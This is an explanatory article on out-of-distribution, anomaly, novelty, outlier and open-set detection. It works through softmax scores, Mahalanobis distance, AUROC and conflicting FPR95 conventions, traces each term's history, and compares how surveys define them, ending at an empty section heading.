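# Out-of-distribution, anomaly, novelty and open-set detection: what the terms mean and what the detectors can promise

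## What is a detector of unfamiliar inputs, and how is it tested?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on. The detector usually works alongside another model, such as an image classifier, and its warning means that the classifier's answer may have no basis in its training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples: a food classifier that is given a selfie, and a self-driving car that should return control to the driver when an unknown object appears. Researchers also call much the same task outlier, anomaly, novelty or open-set detection, partly for historical reasons.

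Such detectors are needed because ordinary machine learning assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions. A classifier learns from training data, which consists of examples labelled with the correct answers. Its developers then measure its accuracy on examples from the same collection that they held back during training. That accuracy carries over to new inputs only if the assumption holds. Statisticians describe the source as a probability distribution and treat every training and test example as an independent draw from it.

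An input is familiar or unfamiliar relative to some distribution, called the reference distribution. In the simplest case, this is the distribution the training data was drawn from. Inputs that count as coming from the reference distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD).

### The cat-and-dog classifier

Suppose a developer trains a neural network on several thousand photographs of cats and dogs and on nothing else. Six new images then arrive.

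| Test image | Correct label | Difference from the training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A dog of a breed rare in the training photographs | dog | the breed is there, but seldom |
| A blurred dog | dog | image quality |
| A cartoon cat | cat | style |
| A fox | neither | the kind of animal |
| An aeroplane | neither | almost everything |
| An ordinary cat photograph that the model labels "dog" | cat | none |

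The blurred dog and the cartoon cat are examples of covariate shift, in which the inputs change in appearance or source but their correct labels are still among the known ones. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, introduces the idea with a cat-and-dog classifier that learns from photographs and is then given cartoons. The fox and the aeroplane are examples of semantic shift, in which inputs appear that belong to none of the classes the model learned. Let P(X, Y) be the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not the set of labels, while semantic shift changes P(Y). Yang and colleagues note that semantic shift also changes P(X), since new kinds of object look different.

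Benchmarks often grade semantic shift by difficulty. A fox would count as "near" OOD because it resembles a dog, and an aeroplane would count as "far". *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, has test sets of both kinds, as well as a stricter "full-spectrum" test that counts images with covariate shift as ID. In that test, a detector should accept the cartoon cat but still flag the fox.

The rare breed and the mislabelled cat fit neither definition. The training data contains only a few photographs of the breed, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an input from such a sparse region can look anomalous even though no distribution has shifted. If the breed suddenly became common among the test images, that would be what the University of Pennsylvania's lecture notes on *distribution shift* call subpopulation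 shift, in which the same things occur in new proportions. The mislabelled cat is an ordinary error of the kind classifiers also make on familiar inputs.

### Why the model has an answer for the aeroplane

The cat-and-dog classifier can output "cat" or "dog" but has no output for "neither". Its last layer computes a number for each class, called the logit, which is larger the more strongly the image's features indicate that class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a photograph gets a logit of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the two exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, and the probability of "dog" is 54.6 / 57.3, or about 0.95.

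Only the gap between the logits matters in this calculation. An aeroplane image with logits of −4 for "dog" and −7 for "cat" also gets a probability of 0.95 for "dog", even though both logits indicate weak support. The probabilities must sum to one, so with two classes the larger can never fall below 0.5. Most classifiers use softmax, but RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* describes designs that replace it with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, which allows all the outputs to be low at once.

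A neural network can give confident answers to meaningless inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

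### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector has two parts: a formula that gives each input a number, called the score, and a chosen cut-off, called the threshold. In what follows, a high score means "familiar", so the detector flags any input that scores below the threshold. A false alarm is a familiar input that the detector flags, and a missed detection is an unfamiliar input that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms.

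The simplest score reuses the softmax output. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed taking the probability of the winning class, the maximum softmax probability:

$$s(x)=\max_{c}\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{k}e^{z_k(x)}}$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for input $x$. The method relies on the classifier assigning a lower top probability to unfamiliar images. For example, an unfamiliar image might get 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", while a typical dog would get 0.99 for "dog". This can fail, as the aeroplane with its 0.95 shows. The method needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs, and it remains the usual baseline.

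A second family of scores looks one step earlier in the network. Before the last layer computes the logits, the network has already reduced the image to a list of numbers, its features, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. Training tends to gather the dogs in one cloud of points and the cats in another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far a new image lies from the nearest cloud:

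$$M(x)=\max_{c}\;-\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The vector $f(x)$ contains the image's features, and $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector for training images in class $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely features scatter around their class averages, pooled over all classes. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of its normal spread. Suppose one feature has a variance of 4 and another, unrelated to it, has a variance of 0.25. A departure of 2 units from the average adds 2²/4 = 1 along the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 along the second, because it is routine in the first feature and very unusual in the second. Because of the minus sign, higher scores mean more familiar inputs, and the maximum selects the closest class.

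Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for the choice. If the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and all classes share one covariance, then the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form. They inferred that the features of a softmax classifier might be roughly Gaussian. But a softmax classifier can work well without Gaussian features, so the case for the score rests mainly on its results. The distance can flag some images that softmax confidently labels "dog", because an image can be far from both clouds and still be well over on the dog side of the boundary between them. The distance does not help if the aeroplane's features fall inside the dog cloud. Experiments are needed to show what the two scores respond to in practice.

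### Counting pairs

To test a detector, researchers usually take one dataset as ID and another, with no classes in common, as OOD. A standard pair is CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries, as ID and SVHN, photographs of house numbers, as OOD. Researchers train the classifier only on CIFAR-10, then use the detector to score unseen images from both datasets and check how well the scores separate them.

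Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) that this amounts to sorting inputs into two groups, whether the OOD images show new classes, corruptions or another domain. The best possible score for this task, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is the input's probability density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. The best score therefore depends on which OOD images the testers chose, and nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs a detector will receive.

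The most common measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of one group that the detector catches against the share of the other that it catches by mistake, at every threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly drawn ID input scores as more familiar than a randomly drawn OOD input, and can be computed as the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which this happens.

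If a detector gives four ID images scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD images scores of 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, there are sixteen pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID image at 0.99 outscores all four OOD images, those at 0.95 and 0.90 outscore three each, and the one at 0.60 outscores two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scoring every ID image above every OOD image gives 1.

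Since only the order of the scores counts, a score can be misleading as a probability and still work as a detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 0.90 on the noise images that received 91% from the digit classifier, because real digits mostly scored even higher. But AUROC doesn't measure how far apart the two groups' scores are. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) compares imaginary detectors that all have perfect AUROCs. In one of them a wide gap separates the two groups of scores, while in another the groups nearly touch, so a slightly misplaced threshold would cause errors.

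### Two opposite false positive rates

A detector in use has one threshold, so most papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on whether the "positives" are the familiar inputs or the unfamiliar ones.

FPR95 measures a different error depending on which inputs count as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) counts ID inputs as positive and sets the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass. Its FPR95 is the share of OOD images that also pass, which is the rate of missed detections. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts OOD inputs as positive and sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images. Its FPR95 is the share of ID images that are also flagged, which is the rate of false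 alarms.

The eight scores above show how much the two versions of FPR95 can differ for the same detector and the same data. With only four images of each kind, "at least 95%" means all four. Passing all four ID images requires a threshold just below 0.60, which also passes two of the four OOD images, so the FPR95 is 50%. Flagging all four OOD images requires a threshold just above 0.97, which also flags three of the four ID images, so the FPR95 is 75%.

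Published figures can be confused in the same way. For maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7% in one comparison, and Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 34.9%. These figures are hard to compare, mainly because the first is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts and the second is the percentage of familiar images that it flags. The two papers also use different networks and OOD images.

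Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in wide use, along with papers that state neither. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), Becktor, Schöller and colleagues noted that papers cite one another's results while switching between the two definitions without comment. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID, but then describes it as a guide to "false alarms", which are the other error. Papers still differ, with *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counting ID as positive and *MorphSNN* (2026) counting OOD as positive. The terms "false alarm" and "missed detection" avoid the problem because their meaning does not depend on the convention.

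AUROC does not depend on which group is called positive, because swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves the same pairs correctly ranked. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another common measure, does change. Precision is the share of the inputs a detector picks out that really are positive, so it depends on how common positives are. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests on the digit classifier, four fifths of the images were OOD. The AUPR was 98% with OOD as the positive class and 76% with ID, while the AUROC was 91% either way.

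Precision matters a lot when unfamiliar inputs are rare. A detector might catch 95% of OOD inputs and raise false alarms on 5% of ID inputs. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs are OOD, it catches 95 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so about one flag in fifty is correct. Its AUROC would be the same if half the inputs were OOD.

The two versions of FPR95 also differ in the data needed to set the threshold. A threshold that passes 95% of ID images can be found with ID images alone. One that catches 95% of OOD images requires a sample of those OOD images, which benchmark testers have but a user may not. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that this second kind of threshold often changes from one OOD dataset to the next, whereas a deployed detector must use a single threshold. They set each detector's threshold to pass 95% of CIFAR-10 images, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% but doesn't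 limit how many OOD images the detector misses. One detector was ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, which refines maximum softmax probability by rescaling the logits and slightly altering each image. It missed 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, and 50.9% of the house numbers. A second detector missed 14.1% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 5.0% of the house numbers.

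## Where did the five names come from?

Each of the five names comes from researchers with their own practical problem. Statisticians were first, and were studying odd measurements by 1887, according to *Anomaly Detection*, a widely used survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009).

### Outliers in a set of measurements

In a much-quoted definition, Frank Grubbs of the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories described an outlier as an observation that "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample in which it occurs". *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-Series* (Braei and Wagner, 2020) quotes the definition from his 1969 paper, and Grubbs repeated it in a 1974 army report, *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*.

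Grubbs wrote for experimenters who had measured the same property several times and found one value out of line. The value might be an extreme result of ordinary variation, in which case the experimenter should keep it. It might also come from a slip in the procedure or a recording error, which would justify an investigation and perhaps discarding the value. To help decide, Grubbs measured how far the highest value $x_n$ lies above the average $\bar{x}$ of all $n$ values, in units of their standard deviation $s$:

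$$T_n=\frac{x_n-\bar{x}}{s}$$

One of Grubbs's examples is the breaking strength of copper wire, measured ten times in pounds: 568, 570, 570, 570, 572, 572, 572, 578, 584 and 596. The average is 575.2 and the standard deviation is 8.70, so the highest value is 20.8 / 8.70 = 2.39 standard deviations above the average. In samples of ten from a single normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the highest value is this far above the average less than 5% of the time, and Grubbs advised investigating the 596. A quicker test, which he credits to Dixon, compares the gap between the two highest values with the spread of the sample. At the same 5% level, the 596 falls just short of being flagged by that test. Grubbs preferred his own test when only one value is in doubt.

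The test compares the doubtful value with an average and standard deviation that include it. The other nine values have an average of 572.9 and a standard deviation of 5.0, so the 596 lies 4.6 standard deviations above their average. When the doubtful value is included, the score for a sample of ten can never exceed 2.85, however extreme that value is. Grubbs's table of critical values allows for this effect. The table also assumes that ordinary measurements follow a normal distribution, and Grubbs warned experimenters not to take the probabilities too literally when the measurements don't.

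Early statisticians mostly wanted to get rid of outliers, because they cared about the estimate and a few bad values can spoil it (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023, *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection*).

### Novel inputs to a trained network

Engineers in the early 1990s had trouble showing that a neural network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop (1994) called this one of the main obstacles to using neural networks in industry. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, he identified novel inputs, which he defined as inputs that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of errors. He proposed a way to measure novelty, studied how novelty relates to the reliability of a network's outputs, and tested the method on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

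Bishop compared each input with a training set that an engineer had collected beforehand, so a new input could not distort the standard of comparison the way the 596-pound reading did.

Researchers monitoring machines and patients had similar needs. Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, a 1993 conference paper from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, addressed fault monitoring where the training data cover only some of the possible faults. Its title uses "anomaly" and its abstract uses "novelty", so the two names already overlapped. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, trained only on "normal" states of a system. They modelled these states with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, flagged data that fitted it badly, and used the method to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

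Other researchers developed one-class classifiers, which learn a boundary around a single kind of data. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Schölkopf and colleagues' one-class SVM has no second class, so it separates the training data from the origin of the feature space. Another method, support vector data description, encloses the training data in the smallest sphere, usually allowing a few points to fall outside.

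A one-class classifier could learn from the cat and dog photographs without labels. It would accept or reject a new image but could not name the animal. In their survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) add that pooling several classes this way discards the information that distinguishes them, and that this makes detection worse.

### Anomalies that an analyst wants to find

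Banks looking for fraud, companies watching their networks for intruders and hospitals looking for tumours in scans are all searching for unusual cases. Chandola and colleagues brought methods from all these fields together under the name "anomaly detection" and defined anomalies as patterns that do not conform to "a well defined notion of normal behavior".

They separate anomalies from noise, which is also irregular but of no interest to the analyst. Whether something is an anomaly therefore depends partly on what the analyst wants to know. They also distinguish anomalies from novel patterns, such as a new topic in a discussion group, which typically become part of the model of normal behaviour once detected.

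Chandola and colleagues divide anomalies into three types:

- A point anomaly is a single item that is unusual compared with all the rest, such as a card payment far above anything the customer normally spends.
- A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its circumstances. If a customer spends $100 in most weeks and $1,000 in Christmas week, a $1,000 purchase in July is an anomaly, although the same amount at Christmas is not.
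- A collective anomaly is a group of items that are unusual together, even though each may be ordinary alone. In an electrocardiogram, a low reading is normal, but a long run of low readings can indicate a premature heartbeat.

To define a contextual anomaly, someone has to decide what counts as context. A bank can compare a payment with the same customer's earlier payments, or with other payments in the same place. A large payment in an expensive shopping district might be unusual for the customer and ordinary for the district. Each comparison uses a different reference distribution, and the payment does not determine which one the bank should use.

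Normal behaviour also changes over time, and thieves adapt their behaviour to look normal. Bishop described novelty detection for an oil pipeline, where no opponent is trying to make new data resemble the training data.

### Open-set recognition and classes missing from the list

Computer-vision researchers usually tested their classifiers on the same classes used for training. In face recognition this is unrealistic, because a camera also captures people who are not in the database. Researchers evaluating face recognition systems were already using the term "open set" when Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave what they believed was the first formal definition of the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*.

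"Toward Open Set Recognition" distinguishes classification, which chooses among a given set of classes, from recognition, which picks out some known classes from a much larger world of other things. An open-set version of a cat-and-dog classifier would have to label cats and dogs correctly and reject anything else, such as a fox or an aeroplane.

They also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

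$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}}+N_{\text{target}}}}$$

The three numbers are how many classes are used in training, how many appear in the test, and how many the system should identify. If a system is trained to identify cats and dogs, and the test adds foxes and aeroplanes, openness is 1 − √(4/6), or about 0.18. Geng and colleagues found that the formula can give a negative result, for example with 10 training classes, 15 test classes and 3 target classes. They corrected it by replacing the number of target classes with the number of training classes.

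#### Open space risk

An SVM with a flat boundary divides the whole feature space in two and labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from the known data open space, $\mathcal{O}$. Their open space risk measures how much of it the system claims for a known class:

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

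Here $f(x)$ is 1 wherever the system recognizes the class of interest, such as "dog", and 0 elsewhere. $S_o$ is a large ball that contains the training examples of that class and the open space labelled as that class. The integrals measure volume, so the risk is the share of the space labelled "dog" that lies far from known data.

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier uses two features. All the training photographs fall inside a disc of radius 1, with dogs in the upper half and cats in the lower half. Let the large ball be a disc of radius 10 around the same centre, and count everything outside the small disc as open space. If the classifier labels the entire upper half "dog", the labelled area is 50π, and only 0.5π of it lies inside the small disc. The open space risk is 49.5π / 50π = 0.99. If the classifier instead rejects everything more than 2 units from the centre, the area labelled "dog"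 shrinks to 2π and the risk falls to 0.75.

A system could reduce this risk by recognizing almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore add the empirical risk $R_{\mathcal{E}}$, which measures errors on the training data, and look for the function that minimizes the sum:

$$\arg\min_{f}\;\{R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)+\lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)\}$$

The constant $\lambda_r$ sets the balance between the two risks.

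Their algorithm, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first and recognizes only what lies between them. They argue that the open space risk of this slab is zero in the limit, because the slab's share of the ball shrinks to zero as the ball grows. But this compares the slab with the whole ball, whereas their formula divides by the space labelled "dog". In the two-feature example, a strip of width 1 that contains all the dogs covers only about 6% of the large disc, but 92% of the strip is open space. As the disc grows, the risk given by the formula tends to 1 for the strip as well. Geng and colleagues repeat the formula but describe it as comparing open space with the overall space, so both readings appear in the literature.

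Neither reading gives the chance of an error. If foxes are common and their features fall among those of the dogs, a system with no open space risk can still label every fox a dog. Scheirer and colleagues used volume because the distribution of unknown classes is unknown, and they presented the formula as only one possible definition.

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) later proposed models in which the probability of belonging to a class falls as a point moves from known data towards open space. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) extended open-set recognition to deep neural networks with OpenMax, a method that lowers the softmax probabilities as an image's features move away from the class averages.

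#### Known and unknown unknowns

Open-set researchers also adapted terms from Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns". Geng and colleagues sort classes into four categories by what information the developer has about them before testing.

| Category | What the developer has | Example for the cat-and-dog classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | labelled examples of the class | cats and dogs |
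| Known unknown | examples labelled as not belonging to the wanted classes | foxes, if the developer adds fox photographs marked "neither" |
| Unknown known | a description of the class but no examples | foxes, if the developer supplies only a list of their features |
| Unknown unknown | nothing | aeroplanes |

The category a class belongs to depends on what the developer has prepared for, so foxes can move from one row to another. Adding a "neither" class to the training data helps with the kinds of object included in that class. Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* that it gives no guarantee for other kinds, because examples collected in advance can only represent known unknowns.

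Tests of open-set systems have a similar limit. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that the testers already know the "unknown" classes and have only kept them out of training.

### Out-of-distribution detection

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed what happens when a system trained on one distribution, $p_0$, operates in another, $p^*$. One of their examples is a cleaning robot trained in factories and then moved to an office, where it might use harsh chemicals or try to wash a pet. They wanted a system that often performs well on $p^*$ and can detect when it is performing badly.

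In a passage on "how to respond when out-of-distribution", Amodei and colleagues discuss what a system should do after a warning. It might ask a person for help, although there may be no time for that. It might also act cautiously or gather more information, for instance by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room. The paper mentions anomaly detection as one of several relevant fields, but its main concern is the model's failures.

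Hendrycks and Gimpel, who cite that paper, turned the idea into a standard task in October 2016. They asked a detector to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong, and whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. They called the second problem in- and out-of-distribution detection. They used maximum softmax probability as the score for both problems and reported the results separately. On CIFAR-10, the score separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.93.

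Their founding experiments included both new classes and covariate shift as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They gave a classifier of newsgroup posts some posts on topics held out of training, and the AUROC was 0.75. They also gave product reviews to a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and counted the product reviews as OOD even though both labels still applied. The AUROC for those was 0.95. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, it was 0.80 on tweets and only 0.61 on blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. They also tested speech with background noise that left the speakers clearly audible.

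In one experiment, background noise raised a speech network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Softmax probabilities detected the unfamiliar recordings poorly in several tests, with an average AUROC of 0.80 across noisy and Chinese speech. An additional module, trained to recognize artificially distorted recordings, reached 0.97. Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that detecting unfamiliar inputs can matter in practice even when they barely confuse the network. This was a reason to treat detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors as separate problems, though later researchers disagreed about which one a detector should solve.

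Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, a year too late. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 preprint contains the phrase "out-of-distribution detection", and Amodei and colleagues wrote of "detecting out-of-distribution failures" four months before that. The later date probably comes from the 2017 conference version of Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, which Liang and colleagues, for example, cite under that year. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, credits the paper with coining the term.

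The new name had few links to the older ones at first. No title in Hendrycks and Gimpel's reference list mentions outliers, novelty, anomalies or open sets, although Bendale and Boult had published on deep open-set networks a year earlier. Researchers also continued to use other names. Liu, Dietterich and colleagues (2018), including Hendrycks, called the detection of new classes "open category detection" and the unfamiliar inputs "aliens".

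### What each group had to work with

Grubbs had only a sample that might already contain the outlier. Olteanu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because knowing the true distribution would make it easy to find the outliers, and knowing the outliers would make it easy to estimate the distribution. A bank with a large file of unlabelled payments has the same problem. Methods for this case usually assume that anomalies are rare, and Chandola and colleagues warn that these methods raise many false alarms when the assumption is wrong.

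Bishop avoided this difficulty by starting from a separate training set. But a training set doesn't show which differences from it matter. A cartoon cat differs visibly from every photograph of a cat, and there is no evident reason why a novelty detector trained on photographs would accept it.

Open-set researchers had a list of labelled classes to decide by. If "cat" is on the list, the system should recognize a cartoon of a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead started from a trained network and used its output probabilities as the score. Two networks trained on the same photographs can give the same cartoon different probabilities, so one detector may flag it while the other accepts it.

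## How do the definitions contradict one another?

Since about 2020, several groups of researchers have tried to define the five terms, and their definitions conflict. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly statistically. Two 2021 surveys, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* and one by Yang and colleagues, compare the tasks. Programmers may know the terms from *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn. Two newer surveys are *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first posted in 2024, and *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which deals with data such as laser scans from self-driving cars.

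In the table, a dash marks a point that plays no part in how the source defines or separates the tasks.

| Source | Training data | What makes an input anomalous | Kind of shift | Must the system tell known classes apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues | – | low probability under the normal distribution | covariate or semantic | – |
| *A Unified Survey* | unfiltered for anomaly detection, clean for the other tasks | marked deviation from a pattern most of the data share | semantic for OOD detection | only in open-set recognition and OOD detection |
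| Yang and colleagues | contaminated for outlier detection | deviation from a normality defined in advance | either for anomalies and outliers, semantic for the rest | only in open-set recognition and OOD detection |
| scikit-learn | contaminated for outlier detection, clean for novelty detection | a position where training data are sparse | – | – |
| *Out-of-Distribution Detection* | normal samples only for anomaly detection | deviation from normal patterns | "perceptual" for anomalies, semantic for OOD detection | in open-set recognition and OOD detection |
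| Li and colleagues (3D review) | – | unusual features or appearance in a known kind of object | covariate for anomaly detection, semantic for OOD detection | – |

### Clean or contaminated training data

Suppose a developer downloads 10,000 images tagged "cat" or "dog", and 1% of them actually show foxes. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, describe such a training set as a mixture:

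$$P=(1-\eta)\,P^{+}+\eta\,P^{-}$$

Here $P^{+}$ is the distribution of normal data, $P^{-}$ is the distribution of anomalies, and $\eta$ is the pollution rate, which is 0.01 in this example. A clean training set has a pollution rate of zero.

*A Unified Survey* uses this rate to distinguish anomaly detection from the other tasks, because anomaly detectors learn from unfiltered data while the others assume clean data. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, anomaly detectors typically train on normal samples only, and contaminated data belongs to outlier detection, though it notes that some authors allow abnormal training samples in anomaly detection. The scikit-learn manual also calls the contaminated case outlier detection, but it calls the clean case novelty detection and counts both as anomaly detection. The two surveys, both from 2021, use different names for the contaminated case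 even though Yixuan Li co-wrote both.

Carreño, Inza and Lozano's *Analyzing rare event, anomaly, novelty and outlier detection terms* gives anomaly detection another meaning. Here the detector trains on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous cases, which makes the task ordinary classification with one very rare class, as when a bank has records of past frauds to learn from.

What a detector can find depends on whether its training data contain outliers. According to the scikit-learn manual, outlier detectors assume that outliers lie in thinly populated regions and so cannot form a dense cluster. If the hundred foxes look much alike, they may form such a cluster, and the detector may accept them as a third kind of normal image. A novelty detector trained only on cats and dogs could flag all hundred, because its training data were sparse in that region. The manual also warns that the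 one-class SVM is sensitive to outliers in its training data and so does not perform very well at outlier detection.

The local outlier factor compares how densely the data surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours. The user has to choose the task in advance. By default, the software scores only the data it has learned from. In novelty mode it can score new data but, according to its manual, gives wrong results on the training data.

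Researchers also use the labels for training conditions in conflicting ways. In *A Unified Survey*, "fully unsupervised" means that the training data are unfiltered, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses "unsupervised" for training on normal samples without class labels. In scikit-learn, a task with clean training data is "semi-supervised". Hojjati and colleagues use "semi-supervised" only when some of the data are labelled, possibly including anomalies, and they call training on normal data alone "unsupervised".

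### Rare or from somewhere else

Ruff and colleagues define the set of anomalies $\mathcal{A}$ by probability density:

$$\mathcal{A}=\{x : p^{+}(x)\le\tau\}$$

The function $p^{+}$ is the density of the task's normal distribution, the true distribution of normal behaviour, which can have any shape. The threshold $\tau$ is low enough that normal data seldom fall in $\mathcal{A}$. Suppose a factory measures one property of its products, and the values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of about 0.058 puts every value above 1.96 or below −1.96 into $\mathcal{A}$. Under this definition, 5% of the products from a production line that is working properly are anomalies.

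Ruff and colleagues report that other authors divide this set by where the input came from. In that division, an anomaly comes from a different distribution than the normal data, an outlier is a rare draw from the distribution of normal data, and a novelty comes from a new region of that distribution as it changes over time. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues drop these distinctions and call every member of $\mathcal{A}$ an anomaly, because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same.

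Hojjati and colleagues cite that review for their terminology, but adopt the three-way division that it sets aside. If horses are normal, they call a zebra an anomaly, a Falabella (a small breed of horse) an outlier, and a new breed a novelty. In the division that Ruff and colleagues describe, all three kinds must lie in regions of low probability, whereas Hojjati and colleagues define an anomaly by its source alone. A fox that looks almost exactly like the training dogs would be an anomaly under Hojjati and colleagues' definition but not under the one Ruff and colleagues describe, because its image lies where dog photographs are common.

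In the division above, something is an anomaly, rather than an outlier, if it comes from a different source. Older statistical writing uses "outlier" for the same idea. Olteanu and colleagues quote a book by Hawkins in which an outlier deviates enough "to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". Following a textbook by Aggarwal, they suggest that the terms differ in degree, with "outlier" for large deviations and "anomaly" for extreme ones. They also quote Grubbs's sentence about outliers as a definition of an anomaly, and *A Unified Survey* quotes it as a definition of "anomaly/outlier".

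### Semantic or covariate shift

Ruff and colleagues add two types of anomaly to Chandola and colleagues' three, both of which have become important with deep learning. A sensory anomaly, such as a cut in the weave of a carpet, differs in low-level features. A semantic anomaly, such as a dog among cats, differs in what the image shows. Semantic anomalies can be hard to find from pixels alone, because a dog may resemble a cat with the same fur colour and texture more closely than other cats do.

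For Ruff and colleagues, anomaly detection therefore includes both covariate and semantic shift. Yang and colleagues also include both, as sensory and semantic anomaly detection. The two newer surveys narrow the term. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses "anomaly detection" for perceptual anomalies and "OOD detection" for unseen categories. Li and colleagues' 3D review likewise matches anomaly detection with covariate shift and OOD detection with semantic shift.

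The 3D review does not keep to this division. It lists three kinds of OOD input that a driving system might meet: an unseen class, such as a kangaroo when the training data come from city streets; a familiar object with unfamiliar features, such as a vehicle with a large bullbar; and a change of appearance caused by lighting or weather. Only the first is a new class, so the other two would not involve the semantic shift that the review assigns to OOD detection.

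Yang and colleagues treat semantic shift as the usual target of OOD detection but allow exceptions. Under their second definition, a detector should flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The same kind of change in appearance can then make an input OOD in one application but not in another. A cat-and-dog classifier should normally cope with a cartoon cat, but the developers of a medical classifier may want answers only on images that match the training data exactly.

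Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that this ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They propose four separate types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

### Telling the known classes apart

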